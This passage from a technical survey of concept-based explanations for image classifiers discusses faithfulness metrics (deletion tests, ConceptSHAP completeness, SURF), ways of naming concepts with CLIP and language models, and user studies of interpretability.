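A set's score is the average of its concepts' scores. The last step corrects for the similarity that photographs of one class already share. The random concept scored 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 on average within a single class.

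With this correction, a perfect shared concept can score almost 1, but a perfect class-specific concept can score only about 0.6, because the similarity can't exceed 1. This makes FaCT's higher scores than CRAFT's hard to interpret. Comparing FaCT with the channels of the original B-cos ResNet-50 is fairer, because those channels are also shared between classes. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels.

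In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that most activated each concept. The concepts came from a set of 200 FaCT concepts and 60 ordinary B-cos channels. Volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the B-cos channels, and every participant's ratings of late-layer concepts had a positive rank correlation with the C²-Score.

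Some participants saw the images with the contributing pixels highlighted, and others saw them without highlighting. For early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, ratings were about half a point higher on average with it. Some of these low scores were probably due to chance, so a second group might have rated the same concepts higher even without highlighting. The study also didn't include CRAFT or any other class-specific method, so it doesn't show whether people find shared concepts easier to understand than class-specific ones.

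## Measuring whether extracted concepts are faithful to the network

The faithfulness of an explanation depends on which outputs it has to reproduce and on which images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, define three levels:

- At the strongest level, the explanation reproduces the scores for all classes on every possible image.
- At the middle level, it reproduces all the scores, but only on the images that researchers used to build it.
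- At the weakest level, it reproduces only the predicted class on those images.

Nobody can optimise the strongest level of faithfulness directly, because the possible images are endless. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest the middle level for developers who are debugging a network, and the weakest for people who only want to know why it gave a particular answer. Their method needs a concept repository, but their definitions also apply to methods without one.

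An explanation can change depending on whether it is fitted to all the network's scores or only to its predicted class. Ramaswamy and colleagues used named concepts from ADE20k to explain a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, and recorded each concept as present or absent. The top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, pillow and building (which counted against the class) when they fitted the explanation to all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when they fitted it to the predicted class alone. They compared six versions of the explanation, and two top-ten lists for the same scene typically had one concept in common.

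Fitting all the scores also kept the explanation much closer to the network's output. With continuous concept values, the average distance across 20 scene classes was 2.20, compared with 23.80 for the fit to the predicted class. Some of this gap is expected, because only the fit to all the scores is designed to reduce that distance.

### The same explanation on different test images

At the two lower levels, a faithfulness score describes an explanation on a particular collection of images. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) shows how much the score can depend on that collection. One of its measures is consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction.

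Suppose a network labels zebras on grass as "savannah" and zebras behind a fence as "zoo", and the explanation in both cases is "contains a zebra". If 90% of the zebra photographs in a test set show grass, the consistency for this explanation is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If only half show grass, the consistency is 0.5, although the network and the explanation are the same.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that even the ranking of methods can change with the population tested. They divided a set of census records into two populations with different shares of high earners and explained the same income classifier on both. Anchors, which explains predictions by simple rules, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), while SHAP, which assigns a contribution to every input feature, had the highest in the other (0.885). The records were tabular, but the same reasoning applies to images. A set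 of fox concepts can score well on foxes and badly on horses, as in the earlier example of the long-face feature, so its score depends on how many horses the test set contains.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Most extraction papers measure faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore concepts in order of importance, like those used for ACE, CRAFT and FACE. A steep fall in accuracy or class score after the first deletions suggests that the network depends on the top-ranked concepts.

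Kumar and Ahuja sort these tests by where they delete the concept. ACE, MCD and HU-MCD delete a concept's pixels. ACE paints them grey, MCD inpaints them, and HU-MCD masks their region inside the network. CDISCO, which finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, has one pixel-deletion test and another that sets the network weights associated with a concept to zero. Fel and colleagues test CRAFT by deleting in concept space, where they set a concept's weight to zero before rebuilding the features. FACE's tests do the same.

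Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these tests for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without disturbing others. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "ear" and (0.8, 0.6) for "fur", and an image contains 1.4 units of ear and 2 of fur. Its features are (3, 1.2). Setting the ear weight to zero leaves (1.6, 1.2), so the first channel, the only one "ear" uses, keeps more than half of its value. Deleting network weights has a similar problem, since several concepts may use the same weights.

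The other reason is that the altered input may be unlike any real one. A photograph with a grey hole lies outside the training distribution, and a feature vector with one concept missing may too. The network's response to such an input may not show how it processes ordinary photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which attackers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations built from those inputs hid the features the model actually used. Averaging over realistic replacements for the missing part would be better, but it takes a lot of computation and requires a good model of real inputs.

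In concept space, the second objection is weaker at the last layer than elsewhere. If only a linear layer follows, setting a concept to zero subtracts exactly that concept's contribution from each logit, however unusual the remaining features are. But the test then has a different weakness, which is that its result depends heavily on how concentrated the contributions are.

Suppose the network scores fox 2.5 higher than wolf, and this margin equals the sum of the concept contributions minus 2.5. One explanation has a single concept contributing 5 and four others contributing nothing, while another has five concepts contributing 1 each. Both reproduce the margin exactly, but the prediction changes after one deletion with the first explanation and after three with the second. The first would therefore score as more faithful on a deletion test.

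The FACE experiments show the same pattern. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how unevenly importance is spread among the concepts with the Gini index, which is 0 when all concepts are equally important and close to 1 when a few dominate. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, the index was 0.895 for FACE, 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.537 for ICE. The three methods ranked in this order on both the Gini index and deletion for all six combinations of dataset and network. The deletion scores could still be right, because the network may rely on only a few concepts, but they can't separate faithfulness from concentration.

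### Rebuilding the features

A surrogate test checks how well the explanation predicts the network's output, without altering the image. Zhang and colleagues' test for ICE passes the rebuilt features through the rest of the network and compares the result with the original output in two ways.

For classification, it counts how often the predicted label stays the same. For the scores themselves, it uses the relative error

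Σ |F − F̂| / Σ |F|,

where F is the network's score for an image's correct class and F̂ is the score from the rebuilt features. If two images have scores of 10 and 20 and the rebuilt features give 9 and 22, the relative error is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%.

This test is lenient in some ways. The label comparison considers only the top five classes, so a rebuilt image can't be classified as any of the other 995 ImageNet classes. The relative error covers only the correct class, so it would miss a large error in the score for a competing class.

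Zhang and colleagues accept that explanations from an approximate model will sometimes be wrong. Where such errors are unacceptable, they suggest replacing the network's final layers with the approximate model. The explanation then describes the working model exactly, but that model is somewhat less accurate than the original network.

### ConceptSHAP and completeness

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* measures whether a set of concepts contains enough information to classify the images. The steps are:

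1. At each grid position, multiply the activation vector by every concept vector, and discard values below a threshold.
2. Train a small two-layer network, with 500 hidden units, to turn these concept scores back into activations.
3. Pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the original network and measure the accuracy.

If a(concepts) is the accuracy from step 3, a(network) is the original accuracy and a(random) is the accuracy of guessing, the completeness score is

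η = (a(concepts) − a(random)) / (a(network) − a(random)).

The paper explains an Inception-V3 that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. A set of concepts that allowed 68% accuracy would have a completeness of (0.68 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75.

ConceptSHAP then divides the score among the concepts, which is tricky because a concept's value can depend on the others. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two patterns is present, and each pattern independently appears in half of the images. Neither pattern alone helps predict the output, so each has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1.

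The paper's solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint reward. It adds the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each concept increases the score when it joins:

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where m is the number of concepts and S runs over all sets that don't contain concept i.

Suppose "ear" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "snow" alone has 0.2, and the two together have 0.7. "Ear" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. "Snow" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. In the example with two patterns, each pattern has a Shapley value of 0.5.

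The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties:

- The values add up to the total completeness.
- Interchangeable concepts get equal values.
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- If someone combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the values combine in the same way.

However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so users with many concepts have to approximate.

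The paper also reports a test with a known answer, using generated images that contained up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Participants had to identify the shape behind each extracted concept. They found all five relevant shapes when the concepts were extracted for completeness, compared with averages of 3.9 for PCA, 3.75 for k-means and 3.0 for a version of ACE. Real photographs don't come with a known answer, but isolated shapes are also far easier to separate than fur and snow.

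A high completeness score doesn't show that the CNN uses the concepts, because the small network in step 2 can learn its own connections. If zebras usually stand on grass, the small network could learn to turn "grass" into zebra-like activations, and grass would raise the completeness score even if the CNN ignored it. The score also compares predictions with the correct labels, so a set of concepts could be nearly complete but lead to different mistakes from the CNN's.

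### What completeness can promise

In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues worked out how completeness relates to reconstruction. They use three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen distribution of images:

- The reconstruction error is the difference between the features and their copy.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and its output from the copy.
- The completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the network's output from the concept weights.

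Unlike ConceptSHAP's score, the completeness error compares predictions with the network's own output. The three errors are related by

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Here L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the features. The left inequality holds because the network's own final layers are one of the functions that could make the prediction.

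For a linear score with weights (3, 4), L is the length of the weight vector, 5. If the copy differs from the original by (0.4, −0.3), the reconstruction error is 0.5 and the output can't change by more than 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The actual change is 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0, because the error lies in a direction that doesn't affect the score.

Measured errors behave somewhat like this. Kůr and colleagues tested five kinds of extraction on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last block of convolutions. They also trained new functions to predict the output from the concepts, as ConceptSHAP does, and these reduced the error by at most about 9%. A learned decoder therefore adds little at the end of this network, and the simpler test by Zhang and colleagues is nearly as informative.

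The framework also covers the contributions that an explanation assigns to each concept. If everything after the concepts is linear, the contributions and a constant add up exactly to the copy's output. Any error in the copy's output relative to the original's is therefore also in that sum.

All these guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution, and they don't concern what the concepts mean, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. The 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50 reconstruct its features perfectly, and so does any rotation of them. Both sets are therefore complete, even if nobody can interpret any of their directions.

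### SURF: a surrogate simple enough to do by hand

Kumar and Ahuja presented Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) at CVPR 2026. They argue that a surrogate should be as simple as the calculation a reader would do to connect the explanation to the prediction. If the explanation lists five concepts with their importances but predicting the output from them requires a trained network, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the output. They also want a test to use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and to count errors on all classes.

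SURF's surrogate for the score of class c is

ŷ(c) = Σₖ α(c, k) u(c, k),

where u(c, k) is the amount of concept k in the image and α(c, k) is its importance for the class. The network's constant for the class is added at the end. If an image has 4 units of "ear" with an importance of 2, and 3 units of "snow" with an importance of −1, the fox score is 8 − 3 = 5. The formula copies the form of the network's final linear layer and has nothing to train.

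SURF reports two errors. SURF-MAE is the mean absolute difference between the network's logits and the surrogate's, over all images and classes. SURF-EMD compares the probabilities p and p̂ instead:

EMD = ½ Σ |p(c) − p̂(c)|.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other, so it runs from 0 to 1. The two errors complement each other because logits have no fixed scale and softmax can hide large errors in them. In the earlier table, copy B has an EMD of zero although both of its logits are off by 5.

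Top-1 agreement, which counts how often the surrogate and the network choose the same top class, can hide large differences between their predicted probabilities. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25. Both choose the first class, so they count as agreeing. But the surrogate has the wrong runner-up, which would mislead someone who wanted to know which class the network nearly chose. The EMD between the two predictions is ½(0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

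### A check with random explanations

No one knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja checked the faithfulness tests on artificial ones. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of photographs in 101 classes. They built a perfect explanation from the network's final-layer weights. Each class has one concept, the direction of its weight vector, and the vector's length is the concept's importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound test should give zero error for the perfect explanation and larger errors as more of it becomes random.

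| SURF-EMD error with each surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's reconstruction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's learned network | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF passed. ICE's test doesn't use the concept importances, so it can't detect that they are random. On ConceptSHAP's test, the completely random explanation scored best of the three.

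However, this set-up puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage. With one concept per class, its learned network has to rebuild 2,048 features from a single number, whereas the original paper extracted 70 concepts together. The check therefore shows that a learned surrogate can fail badly, but not how ConceptSHAP's test performs under the conditions it was designed for.

With random importances, SURF's surrogate still agreed with the network on the top class 97.5% of the time, even though its EMD was 0.862. This is a much more extreme example of the weakness of top-1 agreement than the three-class one.

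### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja scored seven extraction methods on the same network, using five concepts per class. The SAE learned the same total of 505 concepts, but shared them between classes and used five at a time. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of the classes matches the network's. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

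| Method | SURF-EMD | SURF-MAE | Top-1 agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE puts about a fifth of the probability in the wrong classes on average. ICE almost always picks the right class but misplaces 63% of the probability.

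The SAE also had the lowest EMD on two other CNNs, scoring 0.226 on InceptionV3 and 0.567 on VGG11. The ranking of the other methods varied between networks. MCD had a lower EMD than ICE on InceptionV3 (0.327 against 0.595) but a higher one on VGG11 (0.738 against 0.616).

More concepts didn't reliably help. As the number grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was ahead of MCD only when both had few concepts, which qualifies the advantage it showed in its own deletion test. By contrast, Bhusal and colleagues found that FACE's insertion and deletion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts on ImageNet and COCO. The experiments used different methods and data, but the two kinds of test could easily lead someone to choose different numbers of concepts.

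### Why the errors are so large

Kumar and Ahuja give two explanations. The first is that most of the methods fit each class's concepts to images of that class, but SURF then applies them to images of every other class. They expect this mismatch to affect ICE and CRAFT more, because their non-negative fitting is not linear, and MCD and HU-MCD less, because their subspaces cover more of the feature space.

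Their other explanation is that most methods don't require the concepts to account for the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do, but only by including a remainder that can't be shown to users as a concept. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero, since users don't see it.

The benchmark doesn't separate these causes. The SAE's shared concepts did best, which fits the first explanation. But ConceptSHAP's concepts are also shared and did almost as badly as random ones, so sharing is evidently not enough.

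For ICE, algebra supports the first explanation. If a concept's importance is its vector multiplied by the class weights, as Zhang and colleagues calculate it for the last layer, then SURF's sum equals the score from the reconstructed features. The two surrogates are then the same calculation, and ICE's reconstruction is no harder for the reader to follow, though it looks complicated. ICE's poor result must come mainly from SURF's wider set of classes and stricter error measures.

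### Objections to SURF

Those cross-class comparisons are arguably unfair to the class-specific methods. For each photograph, SURF-MAE averages the errors in 101 logits, only one of which comes from concepts fitted to the photograph's own class. As with the foxes and horses, the other 100 errors matter for explaining confusions between classes but hardly for explaining why foxes get high fox scores, so it would help to report the error on a class's own images separately.

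The linear formula is a more serious problem for CRAFT, because SURF multiplies concept amounts by importances as if the importances were contributions to the logit. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, so they are not in logit units and have no sign. If they are too small, the surrogate's probabilities will be too even. For example, logits of (5, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.99, while (0.5, 0, 0) give it 0.45. The order of the classes is the same, but the EMD between the two distributions is 0.53.

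If the network typically gives its top class a probability of 0.89, a surrogate that gave all 101 classes equal probability would have an EMD of about 0.88. CRAFT's EMD in the benchmark is almost the same, at 0.878, even though its surrogate picks the right class 90.6% of the time. A wrong scale can't fully explain CRAFT's results, because it wouldn't affect the rank correlation, which is only 0.068 for CRAFT.

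A test on CelebA, where a MobileNetV2 predicts whether each of many attributes is present in a face, suggests that the lack of a sign in CRAFT's importance scores also matters. CRAFT's attribute accuracy was 19.6%, far worse than guessing. Its concept amounts and Sobol indices are never negative, so apart from the constant, the terms in its surrogate can only raise an attribute's score. If about a fifth of the attributes apply to a typical face, answering "present" every time would give roughly this accuracy.

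Kumar and Ahuja could reply that a reader who sees only a Sobol index can't work out the logit either. That is a fair criticism of CRAFT's importances as an explanation of the score, but it isn't evidence that CRAFT's concept vectors are wrong. A single SURF number doesn't separate faults in the importances from faults in the concept vectors.

SURF's standard of simplicity also favours MCD and HU-MCD. Each of their five concepts can have several dimensions, and the surrogate uses a separate amount and importance for every dimension. With ten dimensions per concept, readers would have to add up 50 products, which few would do in their heads.

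Finally, SURF applies only to the last layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is non-linear, so a weighted sum can't represent it. SURF therefore can't test MACE in VGG16, where several non-linear layers follow it, or the sub-concepts that CRAFT extracts from earlier layers.

The perfect explanation in the randomization check has only one concept for foxes, the network's own "fox" direction. It has zero error but doesn't show whether the network relies on ears, fur or snow. Because an explanation can be this accurate and still uninformative, it makes sense to pair SURF with a test of whether people can interpret the concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja recommend.

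### Where this leaves FACE

The benchmark of seven methods did not include FACE, and Bhusal and colleagues used other measures, so neither paper gives a SURF score for it. FACE's lead over CRAFT and ICE in faithfulness was measured largely with insertion and deletion, the tests that Kumar and Ahuja reject.

Some of the evidence that FACE's concepts are faithful comes from surrogate tests like ICE's, which don't delete anything. FACE did best on KL divergence, and in a comparison by class its reconstructed features kept every correct prediction. Kumar and Ahuja consider KL divergence useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on its own, since no particular value marks an explanation as faithful.

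FACE would probably do badly on SURF because it shares CRAFT's class-specific fitting and Sobol indices. A fairer test would replace the indices with each concept's actual contribution to the logit and report errors separately for images of the class and images of other classes. If FACE then beat CRAFT on both sets of images, the evidence for its advantage would no longer depend on deletion tests.

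## Naming extracted concepts, and whether people can use them

An extraction method returns a concept vector and the image regions where it scores highest, but no name. A person can name the concept after looking at the regions, a model such as CLIP can pick a name from a word list, or a multimodal language model can write a description from the images. The name matters because a reader may remember nothing else, and a wrong name makes even a faithful concept misleading.

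### Asking people

People naming concepts aren't limited to a word list, but they often disagree or find nothing to name. About 28% of PACE's concepts, for example, weren't interpretable. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people about concepts extracted from a ResNet-50 by ACE, MCD and their own method, ConEx.

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
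| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

With ACE and MCD, descriptions of the same concept were only slightly more alike than descriptions of different ones. ConEx did better, partly because it starts from words. A language model proposes attributes for each class, and a segmenter looks for them in the images before ConEx computes any vectors, so ConEx can't extract a pattern that has no word for it.

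The display also affects whether people can name a concept. In the FaCT study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, highlighting raised the rating of an "upward curve" concept by 2.5 points. Letting people give no name also helps. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), the 72 participants could write "no pattern" when they might otherwise have invented a word for a meaningless group of images.

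### Matching a concept to a word list

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Discover-then-Name (Rao et al., 2024) uses this similarity to name the concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in CLIP's image features. It compares each concept vector with the text vectors of the 20,000 most frequent English words and picks the word with the highest cosine similarity.

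Suppose a concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the text vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "bridge" and (1, 0) for "Prague". The similarities are 0.96 and 0.80, so the concept is named "bridge". If "bridge" isn't on the list, the concept is named "Prague" instead. Some word is always the closest, so the rule returns a name even when none fits.

Rao and colleagues found real cases like this. Two of their concepts, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, had the same name. Adding the more specific terms to the list gave each concept its own name. Removing the word for bridge changed their names to "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of those kinds.

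In a study with 22 responses, people judged concepts more consistent when their vectors were closer to the chosen word. Low similarity is therefore a useful warning, though it can mean either that the list lacks the right word or that the concept has no clear meaning.

An ordinary CNN's concept vectors aren't in CLIP's space, so naming them takes an extra step. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) learns a linear map from another network's features to CLIP's. This leaves the CNN unchanged, but errors in the map can also produce wrong names. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which also uses such maps, notes that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so even a good name's vector may not be very close to the concept's.

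### Describing a concept with a language model

A model that writes descriptions can go beyond single words. MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), learned to describe individual neurons from human descriptions of the image regions that most activated them. According to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a rival method, MILAN's descriptions are sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong.

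PCBM-ReD, from Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, uses general-purpose language models instead:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts concepts from CLIP's image features.
2. For each concept, a multimodal model describes the images where it is strongest.
3. A second language model summarises the descriptions as candidate names and scores each from 1 to 10 for the classification task. Low-scoring names drop out.
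4. A selection algorithm picks the names whose CLIP text vectors together best rebuild the image features.
5. PCBM-ReD writes each image's features as a weighted sum of a few of these text vectors, discards the remainder, and trains a new linear classifier on the sum.

The new classifier loses little accuracy. Across 11 datasets it averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained on the original CLIP features. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the averages over three datasets were 76.88% and 77.01%, respectively.

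However, these figures measure only whether the chosen text vectors preserve enough information to classify images, and vectors can do that even if their names describe the images badly.

The scoring step also works against faithfulness. Gong and colleagues ask the language model to favour concepts that are visible, distinguish the classes and don't rely on shortcuts such as the background. In their bird example, "white bellies" scores 8 and "aquatic environment" scores 3. This is sensible when designing a new classifier, but if an existing one identifies pelicans by the water, the filter would remove a concept its owner needs to know about.

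In a study, 39 volunteers rated the full method higher than a version without the scoring step. One question was whether the concepts had a clear causal link to the predicted class, but the answers measure how plausible that link seemed to volunteers, not how faithfully the concepts reflect the model's computation.

### How a vocabulary can mislead like a repository

Extracting concepts from the training images removes the need for labelled concept images, but naming those concepts still relies on outside sources. CLIP and the language models were trained on other data, and a word list can lack the right term, just as Broden can lack a label.

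Of the 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD lost the most accuracy on images of skin tumours, where it scored 81.39% against 83.18% for the original features. Gong and colleagues suggest that general language models may be poor at describing tumours in specific terms.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tested whether three vision-language models ranked images correctly by how red they were, and concluded that the meanings of even simple concepts like this can be unreliable. It also found a way to correct the ranking without retraining the models, but the method requires knowing the right order, which is easy for shades of red and hard for "irregular border" in a skin image.

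A larger vocabulary helps when words are missing. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger vocabulary with a new way of naming specific concepts. For example, a concept for a type of turtle may encode only what distinguishes it from turtles in general, so *CFM* adds the vector of the broader "turtle" concept before looking for the closest word.

They then asked a language model whether the top ten concepts each method named for a photograph were present in it. CFM's concepts were judged present 42.8 percentage points more often than concepts drawn at random from its own vocabulary. For Discover-then-Name, the advantage over random concepts was 20.4 points. CFM also changes the image features and the autoencoder, so the difference can't be attributed to the vocabulary alone. The judge was also an outside model, and it checked only whether a concept was in the picture.

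### A wrong name or an altered concept

If a method extracts a vector before naming it, a bad name doesn't affect the vector. Someone who notices that the vector labelled "prague" represents bridges can correct the label without repeating the extraction. But if the method changes the vector to match a name, correcting the label isn't enough, because the bad name has also affected the vector.

Discover-then-Name keeps the vectors it extracts, whereas PCBM-ReD replaces its own with the text vectors of the chosen names. As a result, PCBM-ReD's explanation can include a concept that is absent from the image. Suppose the text vector for "beak" is (0.8, 0.6), and the second feature responds to water. A photograph of water with no bird has the features (0, 2). If "beak" is the only name available, its best weight is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the explanation includes a beak.

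Rao and colleagues tested their concept names in practice. They trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and limited it to five concepts per class. For land birds these were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". They then sorted the concepts by name into birds and everything else.

Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing them instead lowered it to 28.8%. So the names were good enough to predict what each change would do, even though "clic" means nothing to most readers. This is stronger evidence than a rating, but it comes from one task with ten concepts.

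### Language-Anchored Decomposition

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash and colleagues released in July 2026, chooses the names before it finds the vectors. It uses the same factorization as NMF, A ≈ UV, but fixes the concept amounts U in advance and learns only the concept vectors V:

1. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears". Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.
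2. LAD draws a small red circle at each position of a 7 × 7 grid, one at a time, and CLIP compares each of the 49 altered images with every phrase. This gives a map for each phrase.
3. These maps become U, and LAD finds the non-negative V that best rebuilds the CNN's activations.
4. For a new photograph, LAD keeps V and calculates fresh concept amounts from the CNN's activations, without using CLIP.

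The CNN's activations therefore influence both the vectors and the final maps. But an inaccurate CLIP map can still distort a vector. Suppose the CNN's activations are (4, 0) at a fox's ear, (0, 4) on its forehead and (0, 0) in the snow, where the first feature responds to ears and the second to fur. CLIP's map for "pointy ears" gives these positions 1, 0.5 and 0. With only this phrase, the best-fitting vector is

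(1 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4)) / (1² + 0.5²) = (3.2, 1.6).

The "pointy ears" vector now contains half as much fur as ear. Ordinary NMF with two concepts would have separated the ears from the fur, but left both concepts unnamed.

The problem is worse if two phrases have identical maps, because the reconstruction then depends only on the sum of their vectors, and the data don't determine which part of the activation belongs to which name.

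To test the role of language, Akash and colleagues let the method learn U instead of fixing it. The reconstructed features still led to the same predictions, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language maps steer LAD towards directions that matter to the classifier.

The fixed maps clearly change the result, but this doesn't show that the names are right. Deletion and insertion tests don't use the names, so swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" would leave every score the same. A useful control would fix U with maps for unrelated phrases, such as kitchen equipment when the class is fox. If the deletion score stayed high, the benefit would come from fixing the maps rather than from what the words mean.

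LAD's percentages also need careful reading. The "contribution" beside each name is the concept's share of the reconstructed activations, not of the class score.

The medical tests gave mixed results. On photographs of the retina, LAD's deletion score was 0.954 and FACE's was 0.863. On skin lesions, LAD still scored highest of the methods tested, but only reached 0.418. Its concepts mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, while dermatologists rely more on patterns inside the lesion. For a mole, the map for "irregular shape" formed a ring around the outside. The maps came from a medical version of CLIP, so using a specialised model doesn't necessarily fix this problem.

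The phrases can also be unsuitable. The list for crocodiles included "cold blooded", which no photograph can show. In a test on a vision transformer, the map for this phrase covered rocks and water.

Only LAD among these three methods explains the original classifier:

| Method | Source of the names | Concept vector | Classifier it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | Closest of 20,000 words | As extracted | A new linear classifier on unchanged CLIP features |
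| PCBM-ReD | Language models' descriptions of images | CLIP's text vector for the name | A new linear classifier on features rebuilt from the names |
| LAD | Phrases from a language model | Fitted to CLIP's maps for the phrases | The original CNN, unchanged |

Someone with a trained CNN could also extract concepts with CRAFT or FACE and name them afterwards through a linear map to CLIP. That would leave the classifier and the concepts unchanged, and naming mistakes would be easier to correct.

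### Can people use named concepts?

Even correct names help only if people can recognise the concepts in a picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose repository experiments showed how much explanations depend on the dataset, also studied whether 125 participants recruited online could do this.

Each participant saw ten photographs and had to work out which of four possible scenes the network had predicted for each one. Three groups had explanations, with 8 concepts for one group, 16 for another and 32 for the third. They marked which concepts were present, and the explanation turned their answers into a score for each scene. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

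| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, accuracy is how often the scene that scored highest based on participants' answers matched the network's prediction. All the methods beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. But the concepts had little or no advantage over example images, which also took less time. If the groups were equal in size, the 4.8-point lead for 8 concepts has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

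Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation would identify the network's prediction if someone marked every concept correctly. Anyone who did so would therefore have scored 100%. Participants scored about 35 points lower because they made mistakes in recognising concepts, which a more faithful explanation wouldn't have prevented.

The concepts in this study came from a labelled repository and were shown as words. Extracted concepts usually come with example regions, which might make them easier to recognise, but their names may be worse. The results also don't show that explanations are useless for other purposes, such as finding that a network relies on the background.

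### How many concepts to return

Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing how often each matched the network's predictions. Of these participants, 28% preferred eight concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts. But most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

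Using 32 concepts took much longer than using 8 and didn't improve accuracy, which seems to favour 8. However, because of how the photographs were chosen, the accuracy figures don't reflect the main benefit of a longer list, which is that the explanation can match the network on more photographs. Suppose an explanation with 8 concepts matches the network on 70% of all photographs, and one with 32 matches on 90%. If only answers on matching photographs count, readers would reach the network's answer on 0.70 × 64.8% = 45% of all photographs with 8 concepts and 0.90 × 63.6% = 57% with 32.

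LAD's results show a similar trade-off. Its deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts per class to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, but only to 0.956 with 100.

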